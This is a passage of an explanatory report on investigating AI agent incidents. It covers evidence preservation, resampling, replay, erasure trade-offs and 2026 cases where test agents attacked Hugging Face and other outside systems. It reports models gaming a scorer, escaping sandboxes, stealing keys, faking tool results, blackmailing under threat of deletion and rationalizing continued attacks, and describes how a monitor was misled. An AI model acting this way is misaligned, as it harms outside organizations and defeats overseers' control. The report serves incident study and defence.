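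| Training records and change logs | Where did the behaviour come from? | Only from the developer's copies |
| Interviews and approvals | What did people know and decide? | Partly, from memory |

### Why a transcript alone may not reveal the reason

Investigators need to know why a model acted as it did, because the right fix depends on the reason. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, gives the example of a model that deletes the code that monitors its actions. The deletion looks the same whether the model made a mistake while trying to speed up a program or was trying to escape oversight. A simple filter that blocks deletions until a user approves them would be enough to prevent the mistake, but a model trying to escape oversight would find a way around the filter, so the developer would need stronger and more expensive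 protection.

A model's written reasoning can help investigators by suggesting explanations they would not have thought of. In one case the essay describes, Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results, which appeared deceptive. Anthropic's investigation found that the model had interpreted the material it was given as an attack through planted instructions, which its training had taught it to ignore. Written reasoning is not always accurate, so investigators also need a way to test the explanations it suggests.

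Investigators can use resampling to test what contributed to a harmful action. They cut the transcript at a chosen point, have the same model continue from there many times, and count how often the harmful action recurs. Then they change one thing, such as a line of the instructions, and repeat the process. If the rate falls sharply, the part they changed contributed to the behaviour.

Testers can make the same comparison with a whole scenario. The essay cites experiments by Hopman and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion and blackmailed people in 86 percent of runs. The prompt told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to continue pursuing its goals. When the researchers removed that instruction, the rate fell to 18 percent. The instruction therefore accounted for much of the blackmail, but it doesn't explain the remaining 18 percent.

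They would have learned very little from a single rerun. If an action occurs in 50 of 100 reruns, the true rate could plausibly be from about 40 to 60 percent. A fall from 86 to 18 percent is obvious with samples of that size, but reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points near 50 percent takes roughly 1,600 runs of each version. Investigators need to be able to keep running the model for as long as new questions come up.

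Investigators can also stop the transcript partway and insert a question for the model, such as whether it is connected to the real internet. Anthropic used this method and found that a general question like "What's going on?" often got a different answer from a pointed one.

Resampling has weaknesses too. Anthropic could not perfectly recreate the original environment, so another Claude model simulated the tool results. The harmful behaviour already in the transcript may also have encouraged the model to continue it. Anthropic trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. However, both rely on the model's account of itself, while resampling measures the model's behaviour. Anthropic has the most confidence in comparisons between conditions, since an automated grader that is somewhat too strict or too lenient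 will affect both conditions.

According to the essay on warning shots, replicating an incident requires at least the message history and snapshots of the file system. These may not be enough if the agent used live services, because a website may have changed or the agent may have used up a one-time code. Language models can simulate the missing responses, but investigators are then testing the agent in a slightly different environment.

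### Does anyone need to save activations?

Activations may help investigators check a model's statements against its internal processing. Anthropic uses one tool that translates activations into paragraphs of text, and another that measures how strongly they resemble the activations that usually come before a given word. The paragraphs can contain fabricated details, and the second tool produces only single-word scores. When both tools point to the same concept, Anthropic treats that as meaningful evidence that the model was representing it, but still finds the results hard to interpret. This evidence is indirect, and the activation data is very large.

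Consider a model with 100 layers (successive stages of computation) and a width of 10,000, meaning that each layer passes on 10,000 numbers for every token. At 2 bytes per number, saving one activation vector per layer takes

100 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 2 MB per token.

At 2 MB per token, a run of a million tokens would produce 2 TB of activations, twice the size of the weights on the sealed server. The tokens themselves take about 4 MB, or 1/500,000 as much. The 2 MB figure is a low estimate because it leaves out many intermediate numbers that each layer computes.

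For a large incident, storing activations would take far more space than storing text. Wijk and colleagues report that most of their 1,300 transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If each had 3 million tokens, the text would take about 16 GB and the activations 7,800 TB. Write speed is also a problem, because a server handling 5,000 tokens per second would have to write 10 GB of activations per second, twice the drive speed assumed in the previous section.

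Investigators can recompute activations, such as the key-value cache, to within small rounding differences. They feed the recorded text, including the model's own output, back through the same weights and save whichever activations they want. The model doesn't generate any new tokens, so the random seed doesn't matter. It can also process many tokens at once, because the whole text is already known.

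For the one-trillion-weight model on the sealed server, this would take about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations if the million tokens fit in one context window and the model uses every weight for every token. About half of these operations apply the weights to the tokens, and the rest relate the tokens to one another. Sixteen H100 accelerators would finish in about ten minutes, assuming each does 400 trillion useful operations per second.

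This works only if the weights are the exact version that ran, including any extra training by the customer, and the text matches what the model received at each step. Matching the text is harder for an agent on a long task, because the software may replace earlier text with a summary when the context window fills up, a step called compaction. One transcript that Anthropic analysed contains 1,881 actions and two compactions. To recompute the activations after a compaction, investigators need the summary that the model received.

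As with the cache, a clean rerun won't reveal that an attacker or a faulty chip changed the numbers in the original run. An operator worried about this could save a small sample during the original run and compare it with the recomputed values, allowing for rounding. One layer's vector takes 20 KB, so saving it for every hundredth token of a million-token run would take only 200 MB. Saving everything would take far more storage and mostly duplicate what can be recomputed from the weights and text.

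### Why the same model can give a different answer

Recomputing activations means feeding the model words it has already produced. An exact replay is harder because the model has to produce the same words again by itself.

Random choice is the most obvious obstacle to reproducing a model's output. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Recording the random seed makes it possible to repeat the same picks. Alternatively, the software can always take the most probable token, a setting known as temperature zero. Neither method is enough by itself, because the probabilities can change slightly between runs.

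The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, the answer rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A model performs an enormous number of such additions.

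The order in which a server adds numbers depends partly on other people's requests. To use accelerators efficiently, the server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the software may split up its sums differently for different batch sizes. A busy server can therefore produce slightly different numbers from a quiet one. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the difference can change which one ranks first. The model then continues a different text, and an agent may take a different action. In models that send each token through only some of their weights, rounding differences can also change which weights the token uses.

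Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They gave the openly available model Qwen3-235B the same request about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

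The researchers then rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, a batch of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The improved version took about 60 percent longer than the standard software, which is a substantial slowdown for a busy commercial service but may be acceptable for an agent that moves money.

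Determinism of this kind has to be in place before the incident, and it doesn't remove every source of variation. A different accelerator or software version can still change the order of the sums. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that a replay may depend on how the software prepares the input and which of several models a provider routes a request to. Even a perfectly deterministic model may give a different answer if a document it looks up has changed.

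Investigators don't need exact replay for most questions about motive. They can resample from the recorded text, so the earlier part of the run stays fixed, and measure how the continuations vary. Exact replay is more useful for checking the record. If someone has altered the model's words in a log, a deterministic rerun will produce different ones. This check does not cover tool results, because they enter the model as input and a replay with a false result would still match the log.

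### What each kind of erasure destroys

After every copy of the weights is erased, investigators can still read the transcripts, but they can't resample the model's outputs, ask it follow-up questions or recompute its activations. Training again from the same data would be very expensive and would probably not produce exactly the same model, because rounding and random choices also affect training. An earlier checkpoint could show whether a closely related model behaves similarly, but that is weaker evidence. OpenAI avoided this loss after the Hugging Face incident by deactivating and encrypting its research model and restricting access to it, according to a statement that Wijk and colleagues quote.

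Erasing only the working memory does much less damage after ordinary misbehaviour, if the software has been saving the full context. If it writes to the log every second, about one second of text is lost, and investigators can recompute the activations and cache from the rest. The loss may be more serious after an intrusion, because memory may have held the only copy of the attacker's program and the only signs that someone altered the model's numbers as it ran.

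When only the logs are gone, investigators can still test the model, for example to see whether it tends to approve false invoices. But they can't tell which invoices it approved on the sealed server or what it had read beforehand, so they don't know which inputs to test. Bank statements and suppliers' emails might identify some of the payments but not the agent's reasons for them, and if investigators ask the model to explain a payment now, it will produce a new explanation.

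## What did the 2026 incident investigations show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own archives and found that Claude models had also attacked outside systems. Both companies kept the models involved and most of the transcripts, so the two cases show how much investigators can learn from such evidence. Neither incident involved tamper-triggered erasure of weights, so the cases can't show whether it would have helped. Each company also had considerable influence over what outsiders saw.

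### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and left out its products' safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. About 95 percent of the agents that joined the attack ran on an internal research model, according to Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI had trained this model to be highly persistent and did not intend to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

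Some of the test's tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were in that group. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they had found they could leave messages on a shared internal server. On 8 July, some of them reached the public internet. Over the next few days, about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They gained administrator-level access to parts of its computing infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

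On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the shared server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic brought the server down.

### What the responders kept and what they overwrote

While restoring the server on 5 July, responders found signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running about five and a half hours after they opened the incident, so keeping the old storage did not delay the recovery for long. OpenAI has since dated the first file that agents wrote to the old server to 20 April. It may have used the preserved storage to find that date, but it doesn't say which records it used.

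Preserving the storage did not prevent the attack. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again within a day. OpenAI had the evidence by then, but nobody had worked out what it meant. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents' messages to one another mattered.

The second response began on 19 July, after another alert. Responders stopped the tests, disabled 311 parts of the server that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also reimaged the machines they knew to be compromised, overwriting each with a clean copy of its software, and started rebuilding the systems around them. Reimaging erases anything an intruder has hidden on a machine and any traces of how it got there, though people order it after they have looked at the machine. OpenAI doesn't say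 whether the responders copied the disks or memory first.

OpenAI handled another set of files more carefully. These were stolen data and attack tools that the agents had stored in someone's account at an outside company. OpenAI preserved the files as it removed them from public view, and on 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among them. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to a break-in it had disclosed on 16 July. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account.

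The two companies had been investigating the same attack without knowing it. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected its data. Deleting the files in the outside account could have delayed the discovery, although the server name in Hugging Face's own records might have led to OpenAI anyway. Wiping OpenAI's machines would not have erased those records.

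### Leftover keys

Evidence left in place after an attack can also be dangerous. On 13 July, agents stole a key that the shared server used to approve administrators. They left key material and attack code in a part of the server that other agents could read. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found and used this material to regain administrator access. Agents also read 956 stored secrets that day, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

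The leftover files were evidence of the earlier theft, but they also gave the later agents a way in. OpenAI didn't yet know about the theft, so it had not kept the files deliberately. But a rule that nobody may touch anything until investigators arrive would also have left them in place.

The first response shows a safer way to keep such files. On 5 July, OpenAI took the old server's storage offline so that running agents could no longer use what was on it. Replacing the stolen key would also have made the leftover copy useless while keeping it in the record. Investigators need to know which key the thief took, and a hash is enough to identify it, so they rarely need the key itself to remain valid.

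### Locking the model away

OpenAI quarantined the research model instead of deleting it. By 23 July, it had reportedly shut down everything that used this family of models and locked the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model and other models derived from it. It then moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began encrypting them under new keys.

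Rekeying was a sensible precaution after agents had read so many secrets, because a thief who holds only the old key can't open a file encrypted under the new one. But the old key still opens any remaining old copies, so rekeying works only if the company finds those too.

On 29 July, six days after the reported shutdown, OpenAI identified and shut down another, little-used checkpoint from the same family. An order on 23 July to destroy every known copy could therefore have erased most of the company's evidence and still left a version of the model running. Quarantine can also miss a copy, but the company can still study the copies it has quarantined.

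A locked model is useful to investigators only if someone is allowed to use it. Wijk and colleagues could not query the research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, so during the investigation it was as unavailable to them as a deleted model. OpenAI can reverse the decision to lock the model, but it could not have reversed a deletion. It says it will consider each use separately and allow it only in a restricted, monitored environment.

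In the meantime, OpenAI looked for causes by reviewing the written reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past runs. It found that cheating and unauthorized probing of the surrounding systems had both become more common during the training that contributed to the research model. Training had sometimes rewarded the model for results it got in these ways, which makes training a plausible cause. To test that explanation, OpenAI would have to run the model, or train another version without those rewards.

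### What the outside investigators could study

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

| Evidence | What they had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | About 1,300, including the agents' written reasoning | Just under 10 percent of the activity on the main message board |
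| Messages | Over 70,000 messages and files from the main board | Messages that agents exchanged elsewhere |
| The research model | Transcripts of its runs | Any way to run it |
| OpenAI's systems | Data that OpenAI supplied on request | Direct access |
| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers | – |
| Training since May, and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July | OpenAI's public statements | Permission to investigate |

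How OpenAI selected the transcripts made a large difference to what the investigators learned. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third, it added an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen simply because they mentioned the main message board. The investigators had taken the word "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on the third visit that it was part of the name of an agent that had coordinated hundreds of others.

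To estimate how much was still missing, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that they had slightly over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about six percentage points.

Part of the gap came from container resets. A container is the isolated environment in which an agent works, and resetting one wiped the most recent part of the agent's transcript and returned its memory to an earlier state. Messages the agent had posted stayed on the board, which was on another machine. If investigators find a message but no record of anyone writing it, they know that part of a transcript is missing. The loss would have been harder to notice from the transcripts alone.

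The copy of the message board may not match what was originally posted, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to edit or delete messages. The investigators saw agents try and fail to do this earlier. They thought it unlikely that anyone had changed the board much, but couldn't rule it out because they had no transcripts from 19 July. If OpenAI had recorded a hash of each message when it appeared, on a system the agents couldn't reach, anyone could have checked whether the copy matched the original messages. At least 96 of the transcripts also contain tool results that agents had faked, which a later section discusses.

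Even the evidence the three investigators had was far more than they could read. They used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it, and the model produced well over a thousand pages. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. It was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it was misleading them. They did not notice it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have.

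OpenAI set the investigation's date range and could redact anything that was not already public. It limited the published report to 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they chose some of their wording with the concern that companies might stop inviting outsiders in.

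The agreed scope left out several questions that METR had said such investigations should answer, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's report partly answers the second question, but the outside investigators were not asked to check that report and did not see it before publication.

### Anthropic searches its archive

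OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began looking for similar cases in its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents within a day. All three took place in test environments from Irregular, the security firm that co-wrote the research agenda on self-erasing modules. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

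In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It did so in four separate runs. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database. In the third, an internal research model broke into the systems of a company unrelated to the test.

The earliest of these attacks dated from April. By late July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. The attacks therefore came to light through the transcripts.

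That search also missed an incident, the January attack by an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant runs, and the agent overlooked a group that included the attack. Anthropic noticed the omission in August, while it was collecting transcripts for an outside investigation by METR that had not yet started.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) reports a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts from testing and training. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

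Finding the known incidents again is a useful check on the method, but there were only four. An AI reviewer can also make systematic errors. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, which uses Claude Opus 4.8, on the Mythos 5 transcript, which recorded a serious attack. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left only the actions, the monitor flagged about 50 percent of them.

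Anthropic had kept the transcripts for months without examining most of them. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews afterward, on only a sample of transcripts.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

On 30 July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. (A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools.) Anthropic reasoned that the models attacked real systems because they thought the systems were fake. The models had been told there was no internet, and they often wrote that what they saw was part of the exercise.

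By 31 August, Anthropic had also reported two problems with the models themselves: they interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

Resampling was an important reason for the change. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the internet was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it attack less often. Anthropic reran the model from just before it committed to publishing the malicious package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 percent to about 88 percent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent.

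Another experiment showed that Mythos 5 could recognize evidence that the systems were real when it wasn't in the middle of the task. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the incident by itself, and the copies judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1 percent.

When a message stated outright that a host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 abandoned its original route in every rerun, although in 22 percent of them it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it 90 percent of the time when it came immediately before the model's next action, but only 40 percent of the time when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model tends to carry on with whatever it is already doing.

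In July, Anthropic saw reason for cautious optimism in its internal research model, which had recognized that it was attacking a real company and stopped by itself. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have about a 43 percent chance of stopping within a hundred. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely. The original transcript was accurate, but it recorded only one run, so it could not show how unusual that run was.

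Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but assumed that it had permission to attack. Given more evidence that the company was real, the model still continued to interact with the company's site in 67 percent of reruns, compared with 69 percent before. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 percent, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read data. A firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Clear limits in the original instructions might have prevented this attack. Mythos 5, however, often went back to its plan a few turns after a reminder.

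Anthropic could do these experiments because it still had the models. It could even question the early Opus 4.6 checkpoint from the January incident at least seven months later. That model had tried to give up eight times after its target became unreachable, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the task running. Anthropic has not yet studied the January incident in the same depth.

A checkpoint saved partway through Mythos 5's training helped Anthropic investigate causes. Anthropic trained a second version from that checkpoint, with more exercises that teach a model to respect limits, such as accepting that a task is impossible. It then scored the models for biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, and the median was 6 for the checkpoint, 4 for the finished Mythos 5 and 2 for the new version. Anthropic had left early forms of these exercises out of Mythos 5 and now considers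 that a mistake. It didn't find a single root cause, but it could not have made this comparison without the checkpoint.

### How much the activations added

Anthropic also used the two tools from the previous section to look for signs that the models' internal processing did not match what they wrote. One tool describes activations in paragraphs of text, and the other scores them against single words.

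The word-scoring tool found slightly more uncertainty than Mythos 5 expressed. In sentences that called the environment simulated, activations resembled those for words like "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of positions, compared with 8.2 percent in similar text. The paragraph tool described 234 actions in which the model explicitly called its environment simulated. For 44 of them (19 percent), the description suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic reports no comparison rate, and the tool is known to produce false descriptions, so some of the 44 may be errors.

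The results from follow-up questions were even weaker. In 103 of 2,430 answers, or 4 percent, the paragraph tool repeatedly described the model as rationalizing, for example as "building a justification for continuing". The model was writing an argument that its actions were harmless, so these incriminating-sounding descriptions may only reflect the text.

Anthropic says these results are inconclusive by themselves and only weakly suggest a mismatch. They support the same conclusion as the other experiments, but the case against the July explanation would be nearly as strong without them.

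### What outsiders have been able to check

Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can compare the company's account with the record, but repeating the resampling also requires access to the model. Such checks are worthwhile because even a company with complete transcripts makes mistakes. The day after its September assessment appeared, Anthropic corrected two details, including a statement that the internal research model had broken into several neighbouring systems, when it had tried several but got into only one.

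METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks, with a possible extension, and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to interviews in which employees may share confidential information. METR's staff had less access at OpenAI. Web and news searches in early December 2026 found no METR report on these incidents, so the revised explanation still depends mainly on Anthropic's own experiments.

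In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had also misbehaved in its cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October, the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain what the model did. Because the institute had run the tests itself, it could report what happened without waiting for Anthropic to share its records.

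## How often would erasure be triggered by mistake, and when is it still worthwhile?

None of the alarms at OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026 erased a model, so people could investigate each one and correct a wrong decision later. A tamper response acts before anyone has investigated. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often it is triggered without an attack and how much harm each mistake does.

### Cold warehouses and flat batteries

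Manufacturers of hardware security modules warn their customers about accidental erasure. IBM (2021) says in the installation manual for its 4769 card, a successor to the 4758, that the sensors can respond to "tampering or accident". Either way, the card erases its protected memory, including the key that proves it is genuine, and never works again.

Temperature is one risk for the 4769, which IBM allows to be shipped at −34 to 60 °C but requires to be stored above 1 °C and used between 5 and 40 °C. An unheated warehouse in winter can be too cold, although IBM doesn't say at what temperature the sensors trigger. For the older 4764 card, IBM's *POWER7 information* specifies a thermally insulated box with gel packs and warns that the wrong conditions can trigger the sensors and permanently disable the card. IBM says the 4769 has no X-ray sensor, but doesn't guarantee that a card transported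 according to its instructions will arrive unharmed.

Batteries can also cause accidental erasure, particularly while someone is changing them. Before replacing the 4769's batteries, a technician has to power the card through a USB cable, and IBM warns that any loss of power during the replacement erases the protected memory. One version of the 4758 holds four batteries but the replacement kit contains only two, so IBM tells technicians not to start on that card unless they have two kits.

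Some devices make it easier to recover from a false trigger. According to *Physical Security*, Entrust's guide to its nShield modules, the Solo XC model erases its unprotected secrets if it detects an abnormal temperature or voltage, a low battery or a failed sensor. If staff find a harmless cause, they can restart it. If they can't find the cause, they have to treat the module as compromised and have it destroyed, even if the trigger was false. Vibration seems to be less of a problem. Entrust says that moving or shaking its nShield Connect, a larger unit with its own case, does not set off the case's tamper detection, and neither does replacing a fan tray or power supply.

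Thales, another manufacturer, doesn't erase by default in most cases. According to Thales' *Tamper Events*, its Luna modules stop working but keep their contents when someone opens the case or the temperature goes too far out of range. Customers can choose erasure instead. Milder changes in temperature or voltage only produce a warning in the log. Removing or exhausting the battery always erases the contents.

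None of these manuals gives a figure for how often any of this happens. Petrie and colleagues require a tolerable false-positive rate for AI chip enclosures and want designers to test it thoroughly, but they don't propose a number. They also note that AI accelerators can get hot enough to change the sensors' calibration. Any rate for a sealed AI server is therefore an assumption.

### Ten thousand sealed servers

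Suppose a developer has placed 10,000 sealed servers with customers, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of a false trigger per year. On average, the developer would see ten accidental wipes a year, although a customer with one server would wait 1,000 years for one.

Suppose also that someone physically attacks one server in the whole fleet every ten years, and that the sensors always detect it. That adds 0.1 wipes a year, so the share of wipes caused by a real attack is

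0.1 / (10 + 0.1) ≈ 1 percent.

Even with these excellent sensors, which never miss an attack, 99 out of 100 wipes are mistakes because attacks are so rare. With a tenth as many false triggers, about 9 percent of wipes would be justified, and with a hundredth as many, half would be. More frequent attacks would also raise the share, to 9 percent if there were one a year across the fleet.

Showing that the sensors are this good would take a long time. Even with no false triggers, a test would need about 3,000 server-years, such as 1,000 servers for three years, to show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 0.1 percent a year. Showing that it is below 0.001 percent would take about 300,000 server-years.

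The 1 percent is also an average over very different kinds of alarm. A low-battery alarm from a server that has been in storage for a year is almost certainly caused by a drained battery. A broken mesh on a server that was running normally is much less likely to have an innocent cause. A developer who knows which sensor fired and where the server was can judge an alarm more accurately than by relying on the average.

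False triggers cost more if they destroy hardware. Petrie and Aarne suggest, as a rough guide, that AI developers would accept enclosures that add 1 to 2 percent to their costs in typical circumstances. If every false trigger permanently disabled the accelerators inside the enclosure, a false-trigger rate of 0.1 percent a year would destroy about 0.4 percent of accelerators over four years. A rate of 1 percent a year would destroy about 4 percent, which exceeds that range even before counting the cost of the enclosures or lost work.

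### Monitors that judge behaviour

Software can also raise an alarm based on what a model does. Such a monitor may make thousands of decisions a day, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a monitor, a second model that checks potentially risky actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, on 10,000 actions from employees' real work, a quick first check blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless ones. A slower second check of everything the first had flagged reduced this to 0.4 percent. However, on a separate set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, adding the second check raised the share missed from 6.6 to 17 percent.

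A rate of 0.4 percent is one false alarm per 250 harmless actions. If the errors are independent, an agent that takes 1,000 such actions has a 98 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic can accept this because a false alarm usually leads to a single retry. The monitor blocks the action, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. A person gets involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If every alarm erased the model, hardly any long task would finish.

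OpenAI's figures are for whole runs, so they aren't directly comparable. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months and got about 1,000 alarms of moderate severity, or less than one per 10,000 runs. Many came from staff deliberately testing the system, but the report doesn't give the share that were false. No real conversation reached the highest level. A low alarm rate can also mean that the monitoring doesn't cover the runs where problems occur. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring had focused on coding work rather than on research runs, such as the ones that led to the Hugging Face attack.

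Misbehaviour by coding agents is much more common than an attack on a sealed server. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission in 1.9 percent of sessions in a public dataset. If a monitor caught all of these and raised false alarms in another 1.9 percent of sessions, half of its alarms would be correct.

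Even when the alarm is right, erasure is seldom needed. In one case from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude tried to kill many processes at once, which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of accelerators. The monitor blocked the commands, so erasing the model as well would have prevented no further damage.

People get used to approving requests, so having a person confirm each erasure may be less safe than it seems. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request for permission was clearly dangerous. They refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while the monitor blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers who had already answered at least 50 requests refused the dangerous one only about 5 percent of the time. Someone who confirms ten erasures a year has more time to think about each one. But in the fleet example,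 99 out of 100 requests would be false, and a person who learns this may start to refuse them all.

### When a wipe pays for itself

Four quantities determine whether to erase when an alarm sounds:

- p is the chance that the alarm is real and that erasure would prevent the loss.
- L is the loss it would prevent.
- R is the cost of restoring service after the wipe.
- V is the value of the evidence that the wipe destroys.

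An operator who ignores the alarm loses p × L on average. An operator who erases pays R + V, whether or not there was an attack. Erasing is therefore the cheaper choice if

p × L > R + V.

In the fleet example, p is at most 1 percent, and it is lower if some attackers finish reading the data before the wipe. Suppose that restoring one server costs $120,000 and the evidence on it is worth $80,000. Erasing then makes sense only if L is more than $200,000 / 0.01 = $20 million. (If a real thief would have taken the server and its records anyway, the wipe adds no cost in that case, but this only lowers the threshold to $19.8 million.)

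V is the hardest of the four to estimate. After a false trigger there is no attack to investigate, but the lost records could still be valuable because they may cover an earlier incident that nobody has noticed yet, as Anthropic's archive did with Claude's attack of January 2026.

An operator can reduce the losses from erasure before any alarm sounds. Suppose a backup of the weights and a spare server reduce R to $20,000, and copying the logs to another site reduces V to $5,000. These amounts, like the others in this example, are invented.

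| Preparation | p | R + V | Erase if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Backup and spare server | 1% | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Logs copied elsewhere | 1% | $125,000 | $12.5 million |
| Backup, spare server and copied logs | 1% | $25,000 | $2.5 million |
| Two sensors must agree | 17% | $200,000 | $1.2 million |
| All of these | 17% | $25,000 | $150,000 |

The 17 percent figure depends on how independent the two sensors are. If they were fully independent, they would almost never both fail within the same hour, and nearly every wipe would be justified. In practice, an overheated room or a dying battery can affect both. The table assumes that one false trigger in 20 has a shared cause like this. The fleet then has 0.5 false wipes a year instead of ten, along with 0.1 justified ones, so about 17 percent of wipes (0.1 / 0.6) are justified.

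If two sensors must agree, an attacker can prevent the erasure by disabling either one. Petrie and Aarne's design avoids this by letting any sensor trigger the response alone, but this adds together the sensors' false triggers. Five sensors with a false trigger rate of 0.1 percent each would cause about 50 accidental wipes a year in the fleet. A designer can reduce either missed attacks or false wipes by changing how the sensors' signals are combined, but reducing both requires better sensors.

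If the weights and the logs have separate encryption keys, an operator can also apply the rule to each key separately. An alarm that justifies erasing backed-up weights may be too weak to justify erasing the only copy of the transcripts, which are worth less to most thieves.

### Pausing while people check

If the response to an alarm is reversible, R is small and V is close to zero, so acting on much weaker evidence makes sense. With p at 1 percent, a pause that costs $2,000 in idle machines is worthwhile if it could prevent a loss of more than $200,000, a hundredth of the threshold for a wipe.

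OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind after the Hugging Face attack. The most serious alerts from its monitors now page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a system to end tests automatically if nobody responds to the page.

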